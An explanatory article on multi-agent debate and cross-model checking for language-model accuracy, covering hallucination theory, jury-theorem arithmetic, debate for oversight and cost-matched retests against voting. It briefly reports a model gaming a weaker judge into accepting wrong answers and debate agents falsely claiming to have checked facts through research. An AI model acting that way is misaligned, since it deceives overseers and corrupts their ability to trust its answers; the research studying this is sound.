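# Multi-agent debate and cross-model checking for factual accuracy

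## What debate and cross-checking between models are meant to do

Multi-agent debate and cross-model checking are procedures for getting more accurate answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a debate, several copies of one model, or several different models, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In cross-model checking, a second model checks what the first one produced. Both procedures are meant to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements produced by a model. Language models write these as fluently as true statements, so a reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell them apart by the wording.

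### Why models state falsehoods, and why the falsehoods vary

A language model learns from a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It can pick up some facts that follow a pattern, such as spellings, but birthdays follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the statistics of training lead to errors on such arbitrary facts, even if the training text contains no mistakes. They compare producing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Any model that produces text can be used as a sorter by checking whether it gives a statement a high enough probability. Where false statements far outnumber true ones (each person has 364 wrong birthdays), the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a sorter. If it can only guess when sorting, it is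 wrong half the time, so it will get nearly every such birthday it states wrong. The same proof also recovers an earlier bound. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should state false birthdays for at least a fifth of the birthdays in that text.

Later stages of training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank. A model that always guesses therefore outscores one that admits uncertainty, and developers tune their models to do well on these tests. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes the problem partly to training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them.

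At every step, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one. With the temperature set to zero, the software always picks the most likely token and the answer is the same each time, while higher temperatures let it pick less likely tokens, so repeated samples differ. If the training text repeated a fact hundreds of times, the model gives one answer almost all of the probability and the samples agree, but if the fact appeared once or never, the probability is spread over many plausible answers. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

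*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) tests for hallucinations by taking several samples from a model and treating contradictions between them as a warning. This test can fail in both directions. A model can repeat the same false answer in every sample, or it can answer correctly at first and then give wrong answers at a higher temperature. For this reason, *SAC3* (2023) calls a model's agreement with itself neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. In ten trials, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1, so comparing the ten replies could not have revealed it.

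### One question through each procedure

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) asked instances of a language model which country the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born in. One instance answered Spain, and another answered Havana, Cuba. He was born in Guantánamo, Cuba, so the second answer had the right country but the wrong city.

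An agent is a running instance of a model that gives its own answer, and several agents may share the same underlying model. The simplest way to combine agents is a **majority vote**, which takes the most frequent of the answers they give without seeing each other's work. If one agent answers Spain and another answers Cuba, the vote is tied, and a third answer of Cuba decides it. **Self-consistency** is a majority vote over repeated samples from a single model. A system can also use repeated samples to decide whether to answer at all. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a version in which the model answers once at temperature zero and then several more times at temperature 1.0. A prompted judge compares each new answer with the original, and the system abstains if fewer than half of them match. Voting requires answers that can match, so Du and colleagues could not use it on their biography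 task, because no two free-form biographies are the same.

In **multi-agent debate**, agents answer a question independently, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. When Du and colleagues did this with the birthplace question, the agent that had said Spain changed its answer to Cuba, and the other repeated Havana. Both wrote that they had confirmed the answer through further research, but neither had done any, and the only new material either had seen was the other's reply. The exchange corrected the country but left the city wrong, and Du and colleagues note that the fact on which such agents converge "is not necessarily correct". They also noticed that agents changed their minds quickly on uncertain facts like this one but were very hard to persuade on facts that every copy of the model had answered alike. They suggest that ease of persuasion might therefore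 measure how well a model knows something. Asking the agents for a confidence level had not worked, because they reported high confidence in all of their conflicting answers.

An **aggregator** is a model or rule that turns several answers into one final answer. The simplest such rule is a majority vote. A judge model instead reads the answers, such as "Spain" and "Havana, Cuba", along with any reasons given for them, and picks one. Unlike a vote, a judge can choose a lone agent's answer because its reasons are better, but this also means it can reject a correct majority answer. If the judge only selects from the given answers, its accuracy cannot exceed the oracle ceiling, which is the share of questions on which at least one agent is right.

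**Cross-model checking** uses a second, different model either to answer the question afresh or to judge whether "Spain" is correct. It is meant to catch errors that repeated sampling misses. If the first model answers Spain in every sample, comparing those samples won't reveal the error, but another company's model, trained on somewhat different text, may well answer Cuba. The check often provides only a warning. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. Comparing the answers would have revealed an error but not the correct title.

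### The jury theorem

The mathematical hope behind all this is older than computers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what is now known as the Condorcet jury theorem. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, it concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct, and it makes two assumptions about the voters:

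- Competence: each voter is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than 1/2.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is.

Under these assumptions the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1 as the group grows.

Take three voters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in either case, so its accuracy is 0.784, or 78.4%. (The general formula for three voters is 3p² − 2p³.) For five voters one adds the chances of five, four and three correct votes:

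0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

If five voters make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. When each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single voter. For example, the majority of three such voters who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time.

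These figures are averages over all votes, and a particular vote can be more or less reliable depending on its margin. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each voter's accuracy and q = 1 − p. At 70% accuracy, a unanimous vote of three is right about 93% of the time, while a vote of two to one is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter.

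Independence is the assumption that language models are least likely to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who have seen the same misleading evidence tend to make the same error, even if they never communicate. Language models learn from overlapping text, so they can share errors in the same way. In the extreme case, if three models are each right 70% of the time and all fail on the same questions, their majority is also right 70% of the time. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a majority vote of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek got 59.9% of a set of stock-market calls right, while independent voters of the same skill would have got 64.9% right.

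Repeated samples from one model are independent for a fixed question, since each is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. But a majority vote over them helps only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong on that question. Suppose the correct answer is Cuba, and the model gives Cuba in 60% of samples and Spain in the rest. A vote over enough samples will almost certainly return Cuba. If the proportions are reversed, the vote will almost certainly return Spain, and taking more samples makes that error more likely. A model that is right 70% of the time on average can still favor the wrong answer on many questions. Self-consistency, which relies on this kind of vote, therefore removes occasional sampling errors but doesn't correct the mistakes a model makes in most of its samples.

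Voting can also work without the restriction to two options. A birthplace question has many possible answers, and if the wrong samples give different ones, the right answer can win with well under half of the samples. The vote can fail when many samples give the same wrong answer.

None of this justifies letting the agents talk, because once they read each other's answers, their votes influence one another directly and the theorem no longer applies to the final round. Debate has to help by raising p itself, when an agent sees its mistake after reading another's argument. Du and colleagues observed this in arithmetic. Three agents computed 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 as 236, −214 and 210, and after one exchange all three had the correct answer, 160, which no vote over the first answers could have produced. Agents can check a sum by redoing it, but they cannot work out where someone was born,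 so on a question of that kind an agent has little to go on except what the other agent asserts.

### Debate before a judge

The word "debate" also names a proposal with a different purpose. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes debate for answer generation from debate for oversight. In debate for answer generation, models read one another's answers and revise their own to reach a better joint result. In debate for oversight, opposing arguments are meant to help a judge who might not be able to find or check the right answer alone. This second kind comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI as a plan for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.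 Because an agent can win only if the other loses, neither has any reason to converge.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow the one line of dispute that both opponents thought decisive, rather than survey every consideration about every destination. By analogy with complexity theory, a judge limited to quick computations who checks a single agent's answers can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. The plan depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which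 Irving and colleagues present as an empirical matter. The debaters must also be able to show the judge something that cannot be faked. Two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin, and a similar problem arises with a factual question such as a person's birthplace when there is no document to quote.

The first large tests fit this condition. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not see and a tool that marked genuine quotations from it. Model judges chose the right one of two answers 48% of the time unaided, 54% after questioning a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer (known as consultancy), and 76% after a debate. For human judges the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate,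 while more persuasive single advisers made them less so. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks with models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy on every task. It clearly outperformed a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and a judge who could read the text did better still. On the other tasks the gain was small or absent, and extra turns of debate did not help.

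Later work has mostly narrowed down when debate helps a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested code and logic problems and found a gain only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. A single critique brought most of the benefit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics instead of only to question it. A model trained to satisfy a weaker judge soon learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. Adding a trained critic largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, but only when the critic had a word limit. Without one, the critic won almost every round by writing at length.

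The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), compares human and model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Among model judges without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A vote among humans who had read the debate reached 62.5%, and in the groups that discussed the question afterward, doing so did not improve accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to talk until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

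## Running a debate step by step

A short program can run an entire debate in which models try to improve an answer rather than convince an outside judge. Du and colleagues released the standard version in 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. It uses only a model's text inputs and outputs, so anyone who can send prompts to a model can run it.

### The basic procedure

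1. Send the question to each agent in a separate conversation. Ask for the reasoning and for a final answer in a form that a program can find. Du and colleagues asked for a single number in a box for math problems and a letter in parentheses for multiple-choice questions.
2. Collect the replies. Send each agent a new message that contains the full replies of all the other agents, and ask for an updated answer in the same form.
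3. Wait until every agent has revised its answer, then repeat step 2 with the new replies.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, take the most frequent final answer.

The agents are usually copies of one model with the same starting prompt, so their first answers differ only because of random sampling. At temperature zero, those answers would be identical and the agents would have nothing to debate.

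Researchers number rounds differently, so counting revisions avoids confusion. Du and colleagues call the independent first answers round 1, so their usual setting of three agents and two rounds contains one revision. Others call the first answers round 0.

Du and colleagues wrote two versions of the message in step 2, which they call short and long after the length of the debates they produce. Both present the other agents' solutions. The short version then reads, "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". The long version begins the same request with "Using the opinion of other agents as additional advice". The short wording makes the other answers the basis of the new one, while the long wording leaves the agent freer to rely on its own. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, debates with the long wording reached agreement more slowly but ended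 with more correct answers. After three rounds, GPT-3.5 agents agreed on 96.1% of questions with the short wording and 92.3% with the long one. For GPT-4, the figures were 99.7% and 97.0%.

These models readily agree with each other. Du and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback makes them agreeable, and compared a small Llama model with its chat version, which has had such training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, agents using the first model agreed on 74.3% of questions after debate, while agents using the chat version agreed on all of them. Prompting agents to treat other answers as advice partly offsets this tendency.

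### The treasure chest

Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two agents and a word problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the chest holds 595 gems.

In round 1, Agent 2 made this calculation and answered 595. Agent 1 called the number of rubies x but wrote 2(x − 35) for the emeralds, which subtracts the 35 in the wrong place. This gave a total of 3x + 105. Agent 1 then tried several values for x instead of working it out from the number of diamonds, settled on 40 and answered 225.

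In round 2, each agent read the other's reply. Agent 2 repeated its answer of 595. Agent 1 redid the subtraction and got the correct 140 rubies, but it kept part of its old mistake. It calculated the emeralds as 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 and answered 560.

In round 3, Agent 1 read the same solution again and answered 595, so both agents were now right. A vote after either of the first two rounds would have been a tie.

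Agent 1's second reply contains a real correction, because the agent recalculated the number of rubies from the problem. In its third reply, Agent 1 only says that it agrees with the other agent and does not mention the emeralds, so the text doesn't show whether it had found its remaining error or simply given in.

### Choices at each step

In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 151 debate setups from 141 studies dated 2023 to mid-2025. Most setups let every agent read every other agent's full reply, as in the original procedure. Motger and colleagues found that researchers had adopted this design mainly by convention and had seldom compared it with alternatives.

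**Number of agents and rounds.** Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and one revision to save money, although accuracy on arithmetic kept rising as they added agents or rounds. More agents do not always help. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had agents debate translations from Chinese. Human ratings of the translations fell from 3.69 out of 5 with two debaters to 3.49 with four. In a sample of the debates, Liang and colleagues saw agents losing track of one another's views as the text grew. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, and newer models that handle long texts better may have less trouble with this.

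**Who sees whom.** In 72.2% of the setups that Motger and colleagues reviewed, every agent reads every other agent, but this figure includes all two-agent debates. In a sparse arrangement, each agent reads only a few others, such as its neighbors in a ring. Agents can also debate in small groups that exchange summaries, or send everything to a central agent. A central agent makes the outcome more consistent, but its mistakes affect the whole debate. Motger and colleagues cite work in which sparse arrangements matched the accuracy of full ones while using fewer resources.

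If agents reply one after another, the later ones read the earlier replies first, so an early mistake can influence the later replies. Having all agents reply at the same time avoids this, and the program can request their replies in parallel.

**Full replies or summaries.** Passing on only the final answers shortens the prompts but leaves agents no reasoning to check. When Du and colleagues did this on MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.1% with full replies to 63.0%, about the level of a single agent. Passing on a summary of the other agents' replies gave 73.0%, which is not clearly different from the result with full replies, since the test had only 100 questions. A summary can still omit an important step in the reasoning.

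**Personas.** A prompt can tell each agent to answer as a different kind of person. Motger and colleagues distinguish three types of persona: a background such as medical training, a personality such as stubbornness, and a stance the agent must defend. About half of the setups gave their agents different personas. When Du and colleagues used a professor, a doctor and a mathematician on MMLU, accuracy rose to 74.2%, again a small difference for a test of 100 questions. Agents with different personas still share one model's knowledge, so a persona cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

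**When to stop.** The program can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when all agents agree, or when a judge model decides that the debate has produced an answer. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes a system in which an agent leaves the debate as soon as it gives the same answer twice. Almost all systems also set a maximum number of rounds, because agents may never agree.

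Stopping when the agents agree reduces the number of model calls, but agents can agree on a wrong answer. In another example from Du and colleagues, five workers make 380 toys in ten hours. Two of them make 6 toys an hour each and two make 4, so the fifth must make 18. The two agents answered 22 and 2 in round 1, then 7 and 18 in round 2. In round 3 they both divided the correct 18 by five and answered 3.6, which a program that stops at agreement would have accepted.

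**Vote or aggregator.** Of the 97 setups with a documented rule for the final answer, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required unanimity. Some systems vote first and use a judge only to break ties. Free-text replies can't be put to a vote, so a judge must choose one or an editor model must write a final version from several.

### Three variants

**Opposed debaters with a moderator.** Liang and colleagues designed their debate to counter what they call degeneration of thought, in which a model that has settled on an answer rarely comes up with a new idea when asked to reflect. The affirmative debater gives an answer, and the negative debater is instructed to disagree, give reasons and offer its own answer. The two take turns, each reading the whole debate so far. After every round a moderator, also a language model, decides whether a correct solution has appeared. If none has appeared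 after three rounds, the moderator picks an answer from the full record. Liang and colleagues ran the debate at temperature zero, so the instructions had to create the disagreement that Du and colleagues got from random sampling.

One test question asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. A single GPT-3.5 agent divided one circumference by the other and answered 3, and it gave the same answer after reflection. In the debate, the negative side objected that the circle also makes one turn by traveling around the other, for a total of 4, which is correct.

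Liang and colleagues chose questions whose obvious answer is wrong. On 200 of them, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%, while self-consistency reached 29.5%. But the negative debater must argue against the first answer even when it is correct. When Du and colleagues ran this design on MMLU, it scored 46.0%, compared with 63.9% for a single agent. Liang and colleagues also found that telling debaters to disagree on every point worked less well than a milder instruction.

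The choice of moderator can also affect the outcome. When GPT-4 moderated debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it sided with GPT-4 more often, whichever side GPT-4 argued. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the moderator's own model. But GPT-4 was also the stronger debater, so its answers may have been better.

**ChatEval.** Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *ChatEval* to grade texts written by models instead of answering questions. Its agents share one prompt template but have different role descriptions. Chan and colleagues compared three ways for them to communicate:

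- One by one: the agents reply in a fixed order, and each reads what the others have already written.
- Simultaneous talk: all agents reply at once, which removes the effect of order.
- Simultaneous talk with a summarizer: after each round an extra model summarizes the discussion, and every agent receives the summary.

At the end, the system takes a majority vote if the agents chose between categories and an average if they gave scores.

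*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) used three different models, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, instead of copies of one model. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The revision prompt groups the replies by answer, listing each distinct answer once with the explanations and confidence given for it.

The prompt also contains examples of explanations that have corrected the other agents' answers. Chen and colleagues chose four examples per model, using questions that the model first got wrong and then got right when given a human explanation. The examples are meant to show the agents how to write a convincing explanation. Chen and colleagues left the examples out for datasets without human explanations.

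Discussion ends when all agents agree, or after three rounds. The system then adds up the weights of the agents behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest total:

score(a) = sum of f(pᵢ) over all agents i that answered a

Here pᵢ is an agent's stated confidence, and f is a fixed function that corrects for models' tendency to overstate it. Suppose the corrected weights are 0.9 for an agent that answers Cuba, and 0.4 and 0.3 for two agents that answer Spain. Cuba wins 0.9 to 0.7, although a majority vote would return Spain.

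Chen and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and tested it on 100 questions from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning. The full system scored 79.0%. It scored 77.7% without confidence, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. It scored 76.7% without grouping and 74.5% without the examples. Accuracy fell most when all three agents used the same model. Accuracy stopped improving after the second revision.

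*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) includes prompts for running a version of ReConcile. From the second round on, each agent must state which of the other agents' points it accepts and which it rejects, and why. The agent may also keep its previous answer, which makes the prompt closer to Du and colleagues' long prompt than to their short one.

### Filtering the messages

With many agents, most replies in a round may repeat the same answer. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain why such repetition adds little. If N estimates have an average correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging this number of independent estimates:

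N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Eight estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. The formula behind this figure applies to averages of numbers, so it is only an analogy for debates about answers.

Their method adds a filter between rounds:

1. The program takes a majority vote over the latest answers. It also calculates an uncertainty score for each answer from the probabilities that the model gave its tokens.
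2. A separate model, the filter, reads all the replies and the result of the vote. It returns a list of the agents whose opinions differ most from one another and from the majority.
3. The program passes on the original replies of those agents, along with their uncertainty scores and the result of the vote. If the list is empty, it passes on every reply.
4. All agents revise their answers, including those whose replies the filter left out.

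The filter returns only agent numbers, so it cannot alter a reply. When Nguyen and colleagues had it return the full replies instead, arithmetic accuracy with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, fell from 74.7% to 57.0%. The uncertainty scores require token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

In one arithmetic problem, two of three agents answered 117 and one gave the correct answer, 124. The ordinary debate ended at 117 and the filtered debate at 124. But the filter selects replies because they differ, without checking whether they are right, so it can also draw attention to a lone wrong answer. Averaged over six tasks, the method usually beat the next best by 1 to 3 percentage points. These results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues also reported the better of two rounds for each debate method, which gives debates an advantage over a plain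 vote.

With eight agents, the filter passed on an average of 5.5 to 6.1 replies per round. This gave agents less to read, but running the filter made the whole debate take 3% to 14% longer.

### What a debate costs

Each of N agents makes one call for its first answer and one for each of T revisions, so a debate takes N(T + 1) calls. For example, three agents with two revisions make 3 × 3 = 9 calls. A summarizer or filter adds one call per revision, and a judge that reads only the finished debate adds one call in total. If the agents reply simultaneously, the nine calls take about as long as three made one after another.

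The amount of text grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the question is Q tokens long and each reply is L tokens long. In a revision, an agent reads the question, its own previous reply and the N − 1 replies of the others, which makes Q + NL tokens. All N agents together read

N(Q + NL) = NQ + N²L

tokens per revision. When replies are much longer than the question, doubling the number of agents makes them read almost four times as much.

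If the question is 100 tokens long and each reply is 200, the three agents read 300 tokens for their first answers and 3 × (100 + 600) = 2,100 for each of the two revisions, or 4,500 in total. They write 9 × 200 = 1,800. If each conversation also keeps the replies from earlier rounds, the agents read 3,900 tokens for the second revision, which raises the reading total to 6,300. Six agents would read 7,800 tokens for the first revision alone.

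The table counts the replies that all agents together read in one revision, including their own, and treats a summary as one reply. Sparse connections and summaries make this total grow in proportion to N instead of N².

| Arrangement | Replies read | 3 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | N² | 9 | 81 |
| Ring, each agent reads two neighbors | 3N | 9 | 27 |
| One shared summary, including the summarizer's reading | 3N | 9 | 27 |

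With three agents, neither alternative saves anything. With nine, both cut the reading by two thirds.

Published token counts often leave out the tokens that agents read. Du and colleagues counted only the tokens that agents wrote, on average 528 per MMLU question for a debate and 422 for a vote among six agents. In the example above, nine independent answers would take as many calls as the debate, and the agents would write the same 1,800 tokens but read only 900 instead of at least 4,500.

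## Testing a debate against a vote of equal cost

A debate makes several model calls per question. If it beats a single answer, the gain may come from the discussion or from having more answers to choose from. A majority vote with the same number of calls has the extra answers but no discussion, so comparing the two shows what the discussion adds.

### The first results

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-3.5, with three agents and one revision. They compared debate to a single agent, an agent that criticizes and revises its own answer (reflection), and a majority vote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

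| Task | One agent | Reflection | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | none | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |

For the biography task, Du and colleagues wrote reference biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists and had a language model grade the agents' versions. In the chess task, the agents have to give a legal next move, and the researchers count an illegal move as a kind of hallucination.

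Debate had the highest score on every task. It beat the single agent by 7.8 percentage points on biographies, 7.2 on MMLU and 8.0 on GSM8K. But it beat the vote by only about 4 points on both MMLU and GSM8K, so voting without any discussion achieved nearly half of debate's gain over the single agent on these two tests.

The error bars on MMLU and GSM8K match one standard error for a test of 100 questions. A standard error is the typical amount by which a score would change with a different sample of questions. Debate leads the vote by 4 points on GSM8K. If the two scores vary independently, their difference has a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.9²) = 5.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. On MMLU, the lead is 4.1 points with a standard error of 6.6. Debate's gain over a single agent on biographies is less likely to be due to chance, at 7.8 points with a standard error of 3.2.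 Debate's clearest lead over the vote is on chess moves, at 9.2 points with a standard error of 4.0.

### What a fair comparison needs

The vote in these tests also took less computation than the debate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) note that the vote used three answers per question, while three agents with one revision each produce six.

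The simplest correction is to give both methods the same number of calls. This still favors the debate, which uses more tokens per call because its agents also read one another's replies. In the cost example above, the debate's nine calls used 6,300 tokens, read and written, while an independent answer takes 300. With equal tokens, the vote gets 21 answers instead of nine. If a provider charges five times as much for a written token as for a read one, the debate costs as much as 12 independent answers. Motger and colleagues call for benchmarks that take costs into account.

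These differences matter most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested a small one, Qwen3-8B-think. On one test, a single agent got 85.0% right using 1,473 tokens per question, while debate got 90.0% right using 21,472. That many tokens would have been enough to collect 14 independent answers and take a vote.

The debate and the vote also need equally careful prompts. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer. The model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly tell it to include all of them, but the later feedback asked it to find the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of concepts in the text from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instruction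 into the first prompt, the first draft contained 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. A debate can gain the same unfair advantage if its revision prompt contains instructions that the voters never receive.

No method may use the correct answers while it runs. Some studies of self-correction stopped revising as soon as an answer was right, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3%. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds when the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. Reporting the best of five debate rounds is a milder form of the same mistake. Researchers can avoid it by using a separate set of questions to choose the number of agents, the number of rounds and the wording. They should tune the vote's settings to the same extent.

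Finally, a comparison needs repeated runs and enough questions. In an early test in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a model judged 100 claims from written evidence. Changing the order of the passages changed whether its verdict was correct on ten claims, six in one direction and four in the other. The main test used 300 claims, still too few to detect a difference of three points reliably. Running both methods on the same questions helps, because one can then count the questions that only one method got right.

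### Retests of debate

Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the GSM8K experiment with Du and colleagues' prompts and a version of GPT-3.5. They used the complete test set of 1,319 questions instead of 100, which reduces the standard error of each score to about one percentage point. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Answers generated per question | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | not applicable | 82.5% |
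| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

With six answers, the vote beat the debate by 2.1 points. With nine, it won by 5.2 points, or about 69 questions, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. The second revision did not improve the debate's score, while the vote kept improving with more answers. Debate beat a vote among three answers by 0.7 points, so an experiment that gave both methods the same number of agents would have found a small advantage for debate.

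Huang and colleagues conclude that debate, like voting, finds the answer on which a model's samples agree, except that the model does the counting. But they tested only one model and only arithmetic word problems, which suit voting well because wrong calculations often lead to different wrong answers.

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of tasks, running GPT-3.5 on seven datasets, three of them medical, with many settings for each method. With each method at its best setting, Du and colleagues' debate beat self-consistency on two datasets, tied on two and lost on three. No method was best on every dataset, but Medprompt did best overall. It asks a question several times in randomized form and combines the independent answers, so it is closer to a vote than to a debate.

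Comparing best scores favors methods with many settings, since one setting may do well by luck. Smit and colleagues therefore also chose each method's settings on two datasets and tested them on a third of the same kind, medical or non-medical. On the medical datasets, every method except debate between opposed debaters beat a single agent, and self-consistency and Medprompt did best. On the non-medical datasets, a single agent beat every method except self-consistency and debate between opposed debaters. Only self-consistency did at least as well as a single agent in both groups.

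They also found that debates were strongly affected by the instruction "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". On 376 medical exam questions, a high X improved the opposed debaters by about 15% and Du and colleagues' debate by about 5%, while ChatEval hardly changed. With X at 90, the opposed debaters went from the worst method on the full medical exam to the best, ahead of self-consistency and Medprompt. However, they had tuned X on questions from the same exam and made no comparable adjustment to the other methods.

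This result may not show a benefit of arguing. Without the new instruction, the second debater opposed even correct answers, and the debate was less accurate than the first debater's opening answer. Telling the second debater to agree nine times out of ten removed much of that harm. But on questions whose obvious answer is wrong, more disagreement helped. So the best level of agreement depends on the questions, and it may not carry over to another model. Smit and colleagues reused it successfully with GPT-4, but it worked less well with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model.

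A single call with a worked example in the prompt can be more accurate than a debate without one. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on common sense, grade-school mathematics and formal deduction, with and without such an example. Without it, three debating agents averaged 71.7% and a single agent 67.4%. With it, the debate averaged 73.9% and the single agent 75.6%.

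The debate's gain without an example in the prompt was also limited to the common-sense and mathematics tests, which had 100 questions each. On the 460-question deduction test, the debate scored 70.0% and the single agent 70.2%. The main experiments did not include a vote, so they show the value of a good prompt but not whether a vote would have beaten the debate.

The broadest of these retests is *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), later renamed *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They ran five debate methods on nine tests with four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each debate used about six calls per question, and they repeated the experiments three times.

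The debate methods were compared with chain-of-thought prompting, which here means adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a single call. Each debate method did significantly better than this single call in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of nine tests and four models. Debates usually beat a single agent without the added sentence. With GPT-4o mini they did so in 34 of 45 comparisons, which agrees with the gains in earlier studies.

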